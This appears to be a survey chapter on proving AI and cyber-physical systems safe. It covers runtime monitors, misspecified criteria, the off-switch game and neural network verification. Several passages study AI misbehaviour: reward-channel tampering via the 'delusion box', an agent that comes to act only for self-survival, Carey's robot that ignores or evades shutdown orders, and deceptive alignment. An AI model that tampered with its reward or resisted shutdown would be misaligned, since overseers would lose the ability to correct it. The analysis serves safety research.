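Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method checks a model against the world while the machine is running. It is part of a body of research that proves properties of systems combining computers and physical motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a proof about a model of a bouncing ball doesn't make a car safer, even if the model's file is renamed "car".

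*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes how ModelPlex joins a proof to measurements. Before the machine runs, engineers prove

> A → [α]P

which means that from any starting state that satisfies A, every state the model α can reach satisfies the safety condition P. Software then turns the model into a formula about two successive sets of measurements. While the machine runs, a monitor puts the real measurements into the formula. If the formula is true, the model could have produced this change, so the proof that P holds applies to the new state as well.

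In the delivery robot's model, for instance, braking might always reduce speed by at least 2 metres per second every second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would then stop within 25 centimetres. A tenth of a second after it starts to brake, its speed should be at most 0.8 metres per second. If the brakes are worn and the monitor measures 0.9, the formula is false and the monitor raises an alarm. The cruise-control monitor, by contrast, did not check physical motion.

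The alarm may come too late. With brakes half as strong as in the model, the robot needs 50 centimetres to stop. If it started to brake 40 centimetres from a filing cabinet, it has about 30 centimetres left when the alarm sounds but needs 40 to stop. The theorem covers the robot only while reality fits the model. After that, the robot's safety depends on a fallback, such as a second brake, that must work in a situation the model didn't predict. An alarm during an earlier, harmless stop would be more useful, because somebody could then repair the brakes.

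The monitor also depends on its measurements. A glass door that the camera can't see doesn't affect them until the robot hits it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines that can't observe everything in the model, but even then the monitor can detect a difference between reality and the model only if a sensor registers it.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

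An agent can also use several world models and choose the action whose worst result across them is best. Suppose that the robot gives a probability of 10% to a model in which lorries use the loading bay:

| Route | Value without lorries | Value with lorries | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 68 | 60 | 67.2 | 60 |
| Loading bay | 90 | 5 | 81.5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the average takes the loading bay, while one that plans for the worst case takes the corridor. If one of the second agent's models is right, the true expected value of its choice is at least 60, because 60 is the lowest value any of its models gives for the corridor. The agent doesn't have to know which model is right or how likely each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues use sets of probability distributions in a similar way, but in the prover's model rather than the agent's.

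*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, develops this idea for agents that learn. An ordinary AIXI-like agent needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, but the real world includes the agent itself and many other things too complicated for it to simulate. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of environments, such as all those in which the corridor is always passable in the mornings. The agent assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open, so it can have guarantees about the mornings even if it can't model the afternoons accurately.

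This replaces the assumption that the agent's model is accurate with the weaker assumption that the set contains the real environment. If a glass door blocks the corridor and none of the robot's models includes glass, the value of 60 is no longer guaranteed. Maximising makes this problem worse, because an action whose danger is missing from every model will look good even in the worst case the models predict.

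Allowing more possibilities has a drawback, as it does with a prover's model, and here it can paralyse the agent. The dogmatic prior had to give a high probability to the environment that punishes any deviation, but a planner that considers only the worst case in a single set will obey such a threat if the set contains that environment at all, however improbable it is. Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid this by giving probabilities to their hypotheses and assuming the worst only within each one, but they then depend on a prior again. No agent can be sure of learning to do well if one hypothesis makes the first step to the left fatal and another makes the first step to the right fatal, because it has to choose before it can find out which hypothesis is true.

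### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it lets the mentor, who may be human, choose instead. It defers more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. As it learns, its probability of deferring falls to zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

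The theorem requires that the environment is computable, that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes. Safe exploration also requires that the mentor does nothing disastrous. Even then, the guarantee covers only the long run, so Mentee could still cause a disaster early on by taking an action of its own for which it wrongly predicts a high reward.

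An earlier agent by Kosoy is more cautious. It takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take the same action there. Her theorem bounds the total reward the agent loses because it has to learn, if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. But the theorem applies only to environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can tell apart. The delivery robot can't tell a corridor with a closed glass door from an empty one, so it might copy a mentor who drove through when the door was open.

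A mentor could instead watch the agent and forbid dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise every danger in time, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. They doubt that people always can. A person might avoid harm from some long, unfamiliar sequence of actions only because they never carry it out, and might not recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

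Other designs ask for help when a low reward is likely, or when the situation is unlike anything the agent has met before. The agent judges both from its own beliefs, so it won't ask if it is confidently wrong. The A320's braking logic had no way to represent uncertainty about whether the aircraft had landed. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, which would let pilots act on their own judgement without a request from the software. An override at Warsaw might have prevented the crash, but the commission also found that the pilots wrongly thought both main legs were on the runway. Pilots who made the same mistake while still in the air could use an override to release the spoilers too early.

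## The assumption that the criterion states what people want

The A320's software at Warsaw wrongly inferred that the aircraft was still in the air. An agent with true beliefs can still do harm if its criterion differs from what people want, as the delivery robot did when it drove over the laptop. A safety specification can be too narrow in the same way, and the system can then fail even though the proof is correct.

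### A theorem about reading once

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library of the kind that OSS-Verify checks. Its three functions open a stream of bytes, copy the next few bytes for the caller, and close the stream. The copying function should copy no more bytes than remain, but because of a programming mistake, its limit is the stream's total length.

The library's fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. Before the first read, the whole stream remains, so the mistake has no effect. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the test never crashes. But suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice. At the second read, only 24 bytes remain, but the function compares the request with 64 and copies 40. The last 16 bytes come from memory after the end of the stream. Reading in pieces like this is a normal way to use such a library.

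Lim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in verification is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. They want to replace each fuzz test with a *verification harness*, which uses the input bytes to choose any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. For instance, a program may read only from an open stream. A theorem about the harness then covers every program that follows the rules. They built harnesses for 29 of the libraries in OSS-Verify. On average, these harnesses use 89.3% of a library's functions, while the fuzz tests use 22.1%.

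Nobody has yet proved the new theorems, which are harder. Proving them requires finding a fact that stays true after any number of reads, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. So the difficulty has moved away from proof only for narrow statements, and better statements are still hard to prove. The rules can also be wrong, because AI agents extract them from the code and its documentation. If an agent wrongly concluded that a program may read each stream only once, the harness would exclude the double read, and the proof would succeed even though the bug was still in the program. But the harnesses are short enough for people to review, and Lim and colleagues reviewed them.

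### From ordinary language to formal language

Few people can write a formal statement of what they want, so researchers have used language models to translate for them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reports results for PDDL, a language for describing a planning problem's starting situation and goal. On the Planetarium benchmark, 96.1% of the descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% kept the meaning of the original text. The best model trained specifically for the task kept the meaning in 34.2% of cases. A verifier can confirm that a plan reaches the goal as written even when the description is wrong, which gives what the survey calls false assurance.

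These figures are weak evidence about translation in general. Dantas and colleagues give them the lowest of four certainty ratings, because they come from a single benchmark with a narrow range of tasks. According to *Planetarium* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the benchmark covers only three toy domains, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting floor tiles.

The figures are also out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 60 of Planetarium's tasks in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept the meaning on the first attempt in 93.2% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 96.7%.

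They also tried harder problems that involve time and quantities. Between 93% and 100% of the models' final translations passed automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version. Matching compares structure, so a translation with the right meaning can still fail if it expresses that meaning differently. On Planetarium, for example, Opus 4.7 eventually got the meaning right in every task, but its structure matched in only 77%. Nobody has measured the true success rate on the harder problems, which could therefore be well above 25%.

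Benchmarks include a correct answer to compare a translation with, but someone with a new wish has no such answer. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic instead, and checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with only 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven translations they considered unfaithful. People will therefore still have to read the specifications themselves, as Ammann expects for the Safeguarded AI programme.

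The benchmark texts are also unusual in that they include nearly everything that belongs in the formal version. A person who asks a robot to deliver parcels is unlikely to add that it should let people pass, and even a perfect translation of the request would leave this out.

### What the criterion leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that such an omission can do arbitrarily great harm. They describe the world by a list of numbers, each measuring something people value. People's utility rises with every number, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. The agent's criterion rises with some of the numbers and omits at least one. The agent keeps changing the world until its criterion is as high as resources allow, or as close to that limit as it can get.

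Choose any level of utility u, however low. The theorem is that the agent will end up at or below u under two conditions:

- **Extremes are impossible or bad.** For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction will reach something either impossible or undesirable.
- **An ignored number can fall far enough.** How far depends on u.

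The proof compares the best states by the two standards:

1. Among the possible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest score by the agent's criterion. The first condition guarantees that such a state exists.
2. From that state, the agent could lower an ignored number a little and use the resources this frees to raise a number in its criterion. The second condition guarantees that it has room to do so.
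3. The new state has a higher score, so its utility must be below u, because the first state had the highest score of all those that reach u.
4. An agent that pushes its score towards the maximum therefore passes every state that reaches u.

Suppose the delivery robot divides an eight-hour day between driving and giving way to people. Each activity scores log₂ h, where h is the number of hours the robot spends on it, so halving the time lowers the score by one point. People value the sum of the two scores, but the robot's criterion includes only the driving score.

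| Hours of driving | Hours of giving way | Delivery score | Courtesy score | Utility for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| 7.99 | 0.01 | 3.0 | −6.6 | −3.6 |

If the robot starts in the first row, people are pleased with it at first, because utility rises until its driving time reaches four hours. After that, each gain in deliveries is worth less than the courtesy lost, and utility falls without limit as the time for giving way approaches zero. The robot's estimates are exact throughout, so this isn't a case of the optimizer's curse. In the earlier bound of 2(ε + δ), ε is zero, but no finite δ covers the error in the criterion.

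The second condition also matters. If the robot's hardware forced it to give way for at least two hours a day, it would drive for six, and utility would end at about 3.6. People would then be better off than at the start, despite the omission.

The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. Many omissions from a criterion are harmless because the thing left out doesn't compete with what the criterion includes. For example, a robot whose criterion leaves out the colour of the carpet gains nothing by changing that colour. The theorem also concerns the limit of optimisation, and an agent that stops early may do only good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this among the arguments for limiting how strongly an agent optimises. But nothing in the robot's criterion indicates that it should stop after four hours.

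Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. In the first, the agent keeps everything outside its criterion unchanged, so any gain by the criterion is a real gain. They admit this is difficult when those other things are numerous and unknown. In the second, people keep revising the criterion to contain whatever they currently care about most. Each revision then leads to an improvement, as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. This second remedy works only if the agent lets people revise its criterion.

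### When the criterion refers to sensor readings

Designers could avoid listing what people value by having somebody watch the agent and send it a reward. The criterion then refers to a signal that reaches the machine. The danger is that the AI takes over its own reward channel, as in Yudkowsky's example. Ring and Orseau analyse this danger in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using a device they call the *delusion box*.

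Everything the agent observes passes through this box. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can give it any program to run, including one that replaces every reward with 1, the highest possible value. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as rewiring a sensor.

Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

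> p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.6 will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. For an expected honest reward of 0.9, the threshold is 91%, so even an agent that does its real job well will use the box if it is sure enough that the box exists.

The agent satisfies its decision guarantee all along, since it picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demanding a proof before each change doesn't help either. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use the box too, since its utility function also counts rewards as inputs.

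Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent whose fixed goal is to make a certain observation and about one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box in the long run. Its goal is to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. But few people want a robot whose only aim is to learn. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not as full proofs.

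In a second version, the environment can alter the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to 1 forever can lose that reward only if the environment changes its code. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive, even if its designers wanted it to deliver parcels.

Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to prevent this. They score the state of the world that the agent infers from its observations, not the observations. A robot whose utility function favors an empty corridor would predict that tampering with its camera leaves the filing cabinet where it is, so tampering would not increase its utility. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent then needs an accurate model, but notes that agents with inaccurate models already have simpler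 problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

That reply is fair, but it makes the premise about the criterion depend on the premise about the world model. It also ties the criterion to the model's concepts, which an agent may replace as it learns.

### When the agent's concepts change

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its criterion calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. Suppose the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The criterion has lost its subject. de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, after the word "ontology" for the kinds of things a model contains. The agent can't plan until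 it has translated its criterion into the new terms.

His own method of translation estimates which states of the old model correspond to each state of the new one. It chooses this correspondence, together with one in the opposite direction, so that each model predicts the other's observations and the effects of actions as accurately as possible. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that correspond to it.

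De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers there are five. The third column below shows the values that follow from his correspondence. The last column does the same for a different goal, standing in the second of the original four cells.

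| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would want. The other goal is harder. Suppose the designers chose the second cell because it has a printer. In the five-cell corridor, the printer could be in cell 2 or cell 3. The method sends the agent to cell 2, but neither model shows where the printer is, because both contain only walls and movements. A match between models can therefore preserve a goal's structure without preserving the reason for the goal.

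de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Nobody should expect a general solution from it, and he didn't offer one.

The problem also weakens the theorems about agents that keep their criterion when they rewrite themselves. If such an agent replaces its world model, the formula it keeps may no longer refer to what the designers intended, or to anything.

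### An agent that is unsure what people want

The agents described so far treat their criterion as final. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) suggest instead that the agent should aim to do what a person wants while being uncertain what that is. The person's behaviour then becomes evidence about the right criterion.

They analyse a single decision. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a person. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

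- It can act at once and prevent her from switching it off, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose that she is rational, so she lets the robot act exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(U, 0). This number is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

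> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U]  and  E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

where E stands for the average according to the robot's probabilities. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks U might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because it avoids those losses. If the robot thinks U might be positive, waiting is strictly better than switching itself off. A robot that considers both possible has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, and nobody had to program it to obey.

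For example, the delivery robot might consider a shortcut through a meeting room, with a 60% chance that it is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6.

The result depends on the person's competence. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, so the robot will wait only if e is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the short cut is good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only if e is below 5%. In this example, the robot defers only if it thinks the person is wrong less often than it would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who use a more refined model of human error, reach a similar conclusion and consider it reasonable. A self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler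 to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning makes an overconfident robot hard to correct.

They also point out that in the game, the robot can learn about U only from her decision. If it had another way to learn about U, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

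The averages in the proof use the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit with a model in which only the person learns the randomly chosen U, and the robot relies on its own subjective probabilities. The theorem is therefore a decision guarantee about what a robot with suitable beliefs will prefer.

Watching people may not be enough to correct those beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can learn by watching when every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose the robot sees a person send a colleague along the corridor. If she wants parcels to arrive without disturbing a meeting, the corridor is the only good route. If she only wants them to arrive, the lobby is equally good, and she picks between the two at random. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for the two goals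 can then be only two-thirds sure that she wants to avoid disturbing the meeting, even if she never makes a mistake. If both goals favoured the same routes, the robot would learn nothing about her goal from her choice.

### When the uncertainty leaves out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the robot that represents what people might want. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth

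> 2 − 52θ

The person knows θ, which is 0 or 1. The robot assigns equal probability to both values and has to learn which is right from the person's advice. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers it to the safe action whatever the person advises. It also refuses orders to shut down, because shutting down is worth only 0.

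In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1. The person then loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Nothing in the example is worth more than 2, so her average can't exceed 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and she would do better not to use the robot.

This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which gives the robot a positive reason to wait only if it thinks its action might be harmful. Carey's faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it judges the action good for both values. It also assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order, so it can treat an order to stop as a mistake.

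Carey then tries several repairs, and asks whether any human strategy gives a positive average result.

| Design of the robot | What the faulty robot does | Positive average possible? |
|---|---|---|
| No special shutdown code | Ignores the order | No |
| Fixed code that obeys a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but the robot can avoid situations where the order works | Avoids them | No |
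| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | No |
| Compensation for shutting down, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Compensation for shutting down, and avoidance gains a little | Avoids the order | No |

In the second row, the person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Nine in ten robots don't have the error and earn 1, while the faulty ones earn 0, so the average is 0.9. In the last two rows, the robot receives as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by carrying on, so whether this works depends on a trivial loss or gain. Carey thinks a small gain, for instance from using the parts of the shutdown button for something else, is just as realistic as a small loss.

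Another proposal makes the robot obey for a trial period and continue to obey if its model predicts people's orders badly. Carey describes a robot whose list of actions has a single entry for a good action and a bad one. It sees people choose that entry every time, so it predicts their orders perfectly and passes the test. Then it starts to carry out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders from then on. The mistake is in how the robot classifies actions, so more observations classified the same way can't reveal it.

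Carey concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on error-free code for the robot's probabilities and its model of what people want, because people need the button most when that code is wrong. He would instead assume only that a small shutdown module works correctly. Engineers could prove that the module issues "stop" whenever the signal arrives, much as they could for the delivery robot.

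That proof would not cover a robot that prevents the signal from arriving. Carey therefore adds that the robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it, even if the robot's criterion, probabilities or list of actions is wrong. These requirements concern the whole decision procedure, so verifying the module alone can't show that they are met. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe a system that meets them, but he doesn't describe one.

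## Systems whose decision procedure was learned

Carey's shutdown module is easy to verify because an engineer wrote out its branches, and a prover can follow each one. Nobody writes out a neural network's decisions this way. Suppose the delivery robot's designers replace its two-branch program with a network trained on recordings of a human driver. The new code multiplies the numbers from the camera by a table of weights, adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero, and repeats this for several layers. If the final score is positive, the robot stops.

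A prover can show that this code does the arithmetic correctly and always finishes, but that is true for any numbers in the table, including ones that would make the robot drive into filing cabinets. The robot's choices depend on these numbers, the weights, which come from training and not from a programmer. The old proof followed a branch that began with the variable "obstacle", which the new code doesn't have.

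### Three things a proof could be about

A theorem about a learned system can concern the training algorithm, the trained network as a function from inputs to outputs, or a goal that researchers infer from the weights.

| Subject of the proof | Example of a theorem | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Training finds the weights with the lowest error on the recordings | What the robot does in a corridor nobody recorded |
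| Trained function | The robot stops for every image that differs only slightly from this one | All other images |
| Inferred goal | The network picks the action that its internal goal ranks highest | Whether researchers have identified the goal correctly |

A theorem about a network's inferred goal would come closest to Yudkowsky's "will always try to be Friendly". To state it, researchers would have to find the network's beliefs and decision criterion in its weights, and the network may not have either.

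### Why a theorem about training doesn't carry over

A theorem about the training algorithm would be the most convenient, because one proof would cover every network the algorithm produces. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why those networks might still be unsafe. Training searches for weights that score well by a training objective. The resulting network may itself search for actions that score well by an objective of its own, which no programmer chose. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Many trained networks are probably not mesa-optimizers, since a system can do its job well without searching for anything, like a bottle cap that keeps water in because people designed it well.

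In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to find its way through mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Suppose someone proved that the trained agent gets the highest possible reward in every training maze. The theorem would hold whether the agent had learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that seeks red things would competently find its way to the furniture. The theorem would also hold for an agent that understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*.

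This argument was conceptual and did not measure how often training goes wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on a yearly contest between verification tools, now gives measurements for some small networks. Two of the networks in the contest classify sentences. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded sentences without changing their meaning and drew a box in the 30-dimensional space around each group of rewordings. They then trained the networks specifically to resist attacks inside such boxes.

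The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes in the contest. In 418, the network gives the right answer everywhere. In the other 662, the tools found a point where it gives the wrong one. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the filter doesn't necessarily fail for 61% of users. Still, the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in most of the boxes, even though it was trained specifically to avoid this.

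Evidence about large language models is less precise. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. But Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 agents built on such models scored above 60% for safety. Newer models may do better. It is also unclear from the score whether the training failed to carry over to agents' work or never covered it.

### Proving a property of the trained network

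If the theorem has to be about the finished network, a verifier needs a way to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network reads the brightness of two patches of the robot's camera image, a and b, and computes

> score = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b) − 0.5

The robot stops if the score is positive. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.5. To prove that the robot still stops when each reading is off by up to 0.15, a verifier can proceed as follows:

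1. a lies between 0.85 and 1.15, and b between 0.35 and 0.65. So a + b is at least 1.2, and a − b is at most 0.8.
2. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. This proves nothing, because a negative score would make the robot drive. The bound is too pessimistic, since it takes a to be 0.85 in one place and 1.15 in another.
3. The verifier splits the range of a at 1. If a is at most 1, then a − b is at most 0.65, and the score is at least 1.2 − 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.05.
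4. If a is at least 1, then a + b is at least 1.35, and the score is at least 1.35 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.05.

The robot therefore stops for every pair of readings in the range. The true minimum is 0.2, so the certified bound is still loose, but it is tight enough to prove this. In a deep network, the looseness grows from layer to layer, and the verifier may need an enormous number of splits. The winning tool in the competition, α,β-CROWN, also uses splitting, with tighter bounds that track how different terms depend on the same input.

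It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, where solving means either proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules within given ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Predictor for power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
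| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | Answer stays right when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Answer stays right when all pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16 but much harder to verify.

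Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's builders had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so it can't expose a tool that reports proofs too readily. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers on record, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude write it in about two months. Anyone who relies on these proofs has to trust the tools that produced them. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

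Most of the image properties concern only images close to one picture. The robot's owners want it to stop for every image that shows a glass door, but nobody has a formula that picks out those images, which is why they need to train a network. The collision-avoidance networks avoid this problem because their five inputs are quantities that describe the aircraft's situation, which other equipment has to measure.

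The competition also concerns the network by itself. Sasaki and colleagues, reporting on a companion contest in 2026, contrast this with proving how a vehicle behaves when a network steers it. Such a proof requires a model of the vehicle, so it is an outcome guarantee.

Language models have too many possible inputs to list. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces, and a verifier that sees only the model's answers may have to try them all. Proof becomes feasible only if a grammar or a formula describes the inputs of interest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses five sample inputs to give certified bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

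### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier could do better by using information about how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. *Mechanistic interpretability* means working out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. Here, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer.

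| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts that choose a number and copy it separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how each part works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for the rest. It needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every sequence, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The shortest proof has a far weaker bound because the explanation is not quite complete. The weights also contain small irregularities that the researchers couldn't explain, and a proof has to assume these always do the most damage possible. With inputs such as 50, 49, 49 and 49, the largest number gets only a little over half the attention, so there isn't much room for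 error.

The theorem is also about an average, so it would still hold if a network failed on any 4.69% of inputs. An agent that searches for high estimates might find exactly those inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a general test of explanations, since a faithful one should give a tighter bound with a shorter proof. Wu and colleagues later confirmed this for networks that had learned operations from group theory. But someone had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how software could in principle produce one from a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity in many layers with a single list of features. If ε is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

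> K·ε + δ

where K measures how much a layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error the layer adds. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, an error bound that starts at zero reaches 10.23 after ten layers, a thousand times the error of a single layer. The researchers obtained useful bounds for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but none for the whole model.

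Reading a goal out of a network is even harder. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the simpler stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. In one example, the stand-in's strongest features for a sentence described culturing a pathogen, but after a synonym was swapped in, the strongest features described workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second. In one stand-in for GPT-2, the 20 strongest features before and after a single word was replaced had an overlap of 0.27 in the worst layer, where 1 means no change.

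The stand-ins are only part of the problem, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of such replacements. Ladner and Althoff cut the certified limit on a stand-in's error by about 90% by retraining it, but they could still prove that a feature would survive a rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Their proofs also treat each layer separately, since current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model. These methods are far from proving that a language model always pursues some goal, given its beliefs.

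### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Some people conclude from results in logic, usually this one, that verifying an AI is impossible.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never commands the robot to drive at an obstacle". Given any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then commands the robot to drive at whatever is in front of it. The new program has the property exactly when P runs forever, because it gives the command only after P finishes. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

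The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the two-line proof about the delivery robot shows. Designers can also write programs with a proof in mind, or repair existing ones as OSS-Verify does, and refuse to run any program without a proof. They will then reject some good programs, as with a Gödel machine.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to one pass through a network of fixed size. Such a network always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so trying them all would settle any question about its outputs, but the number of inputs is an obstacle. The theorem becomes relevant for an agent that can write and run programs of any length, though a designer can limit which programs it may run.

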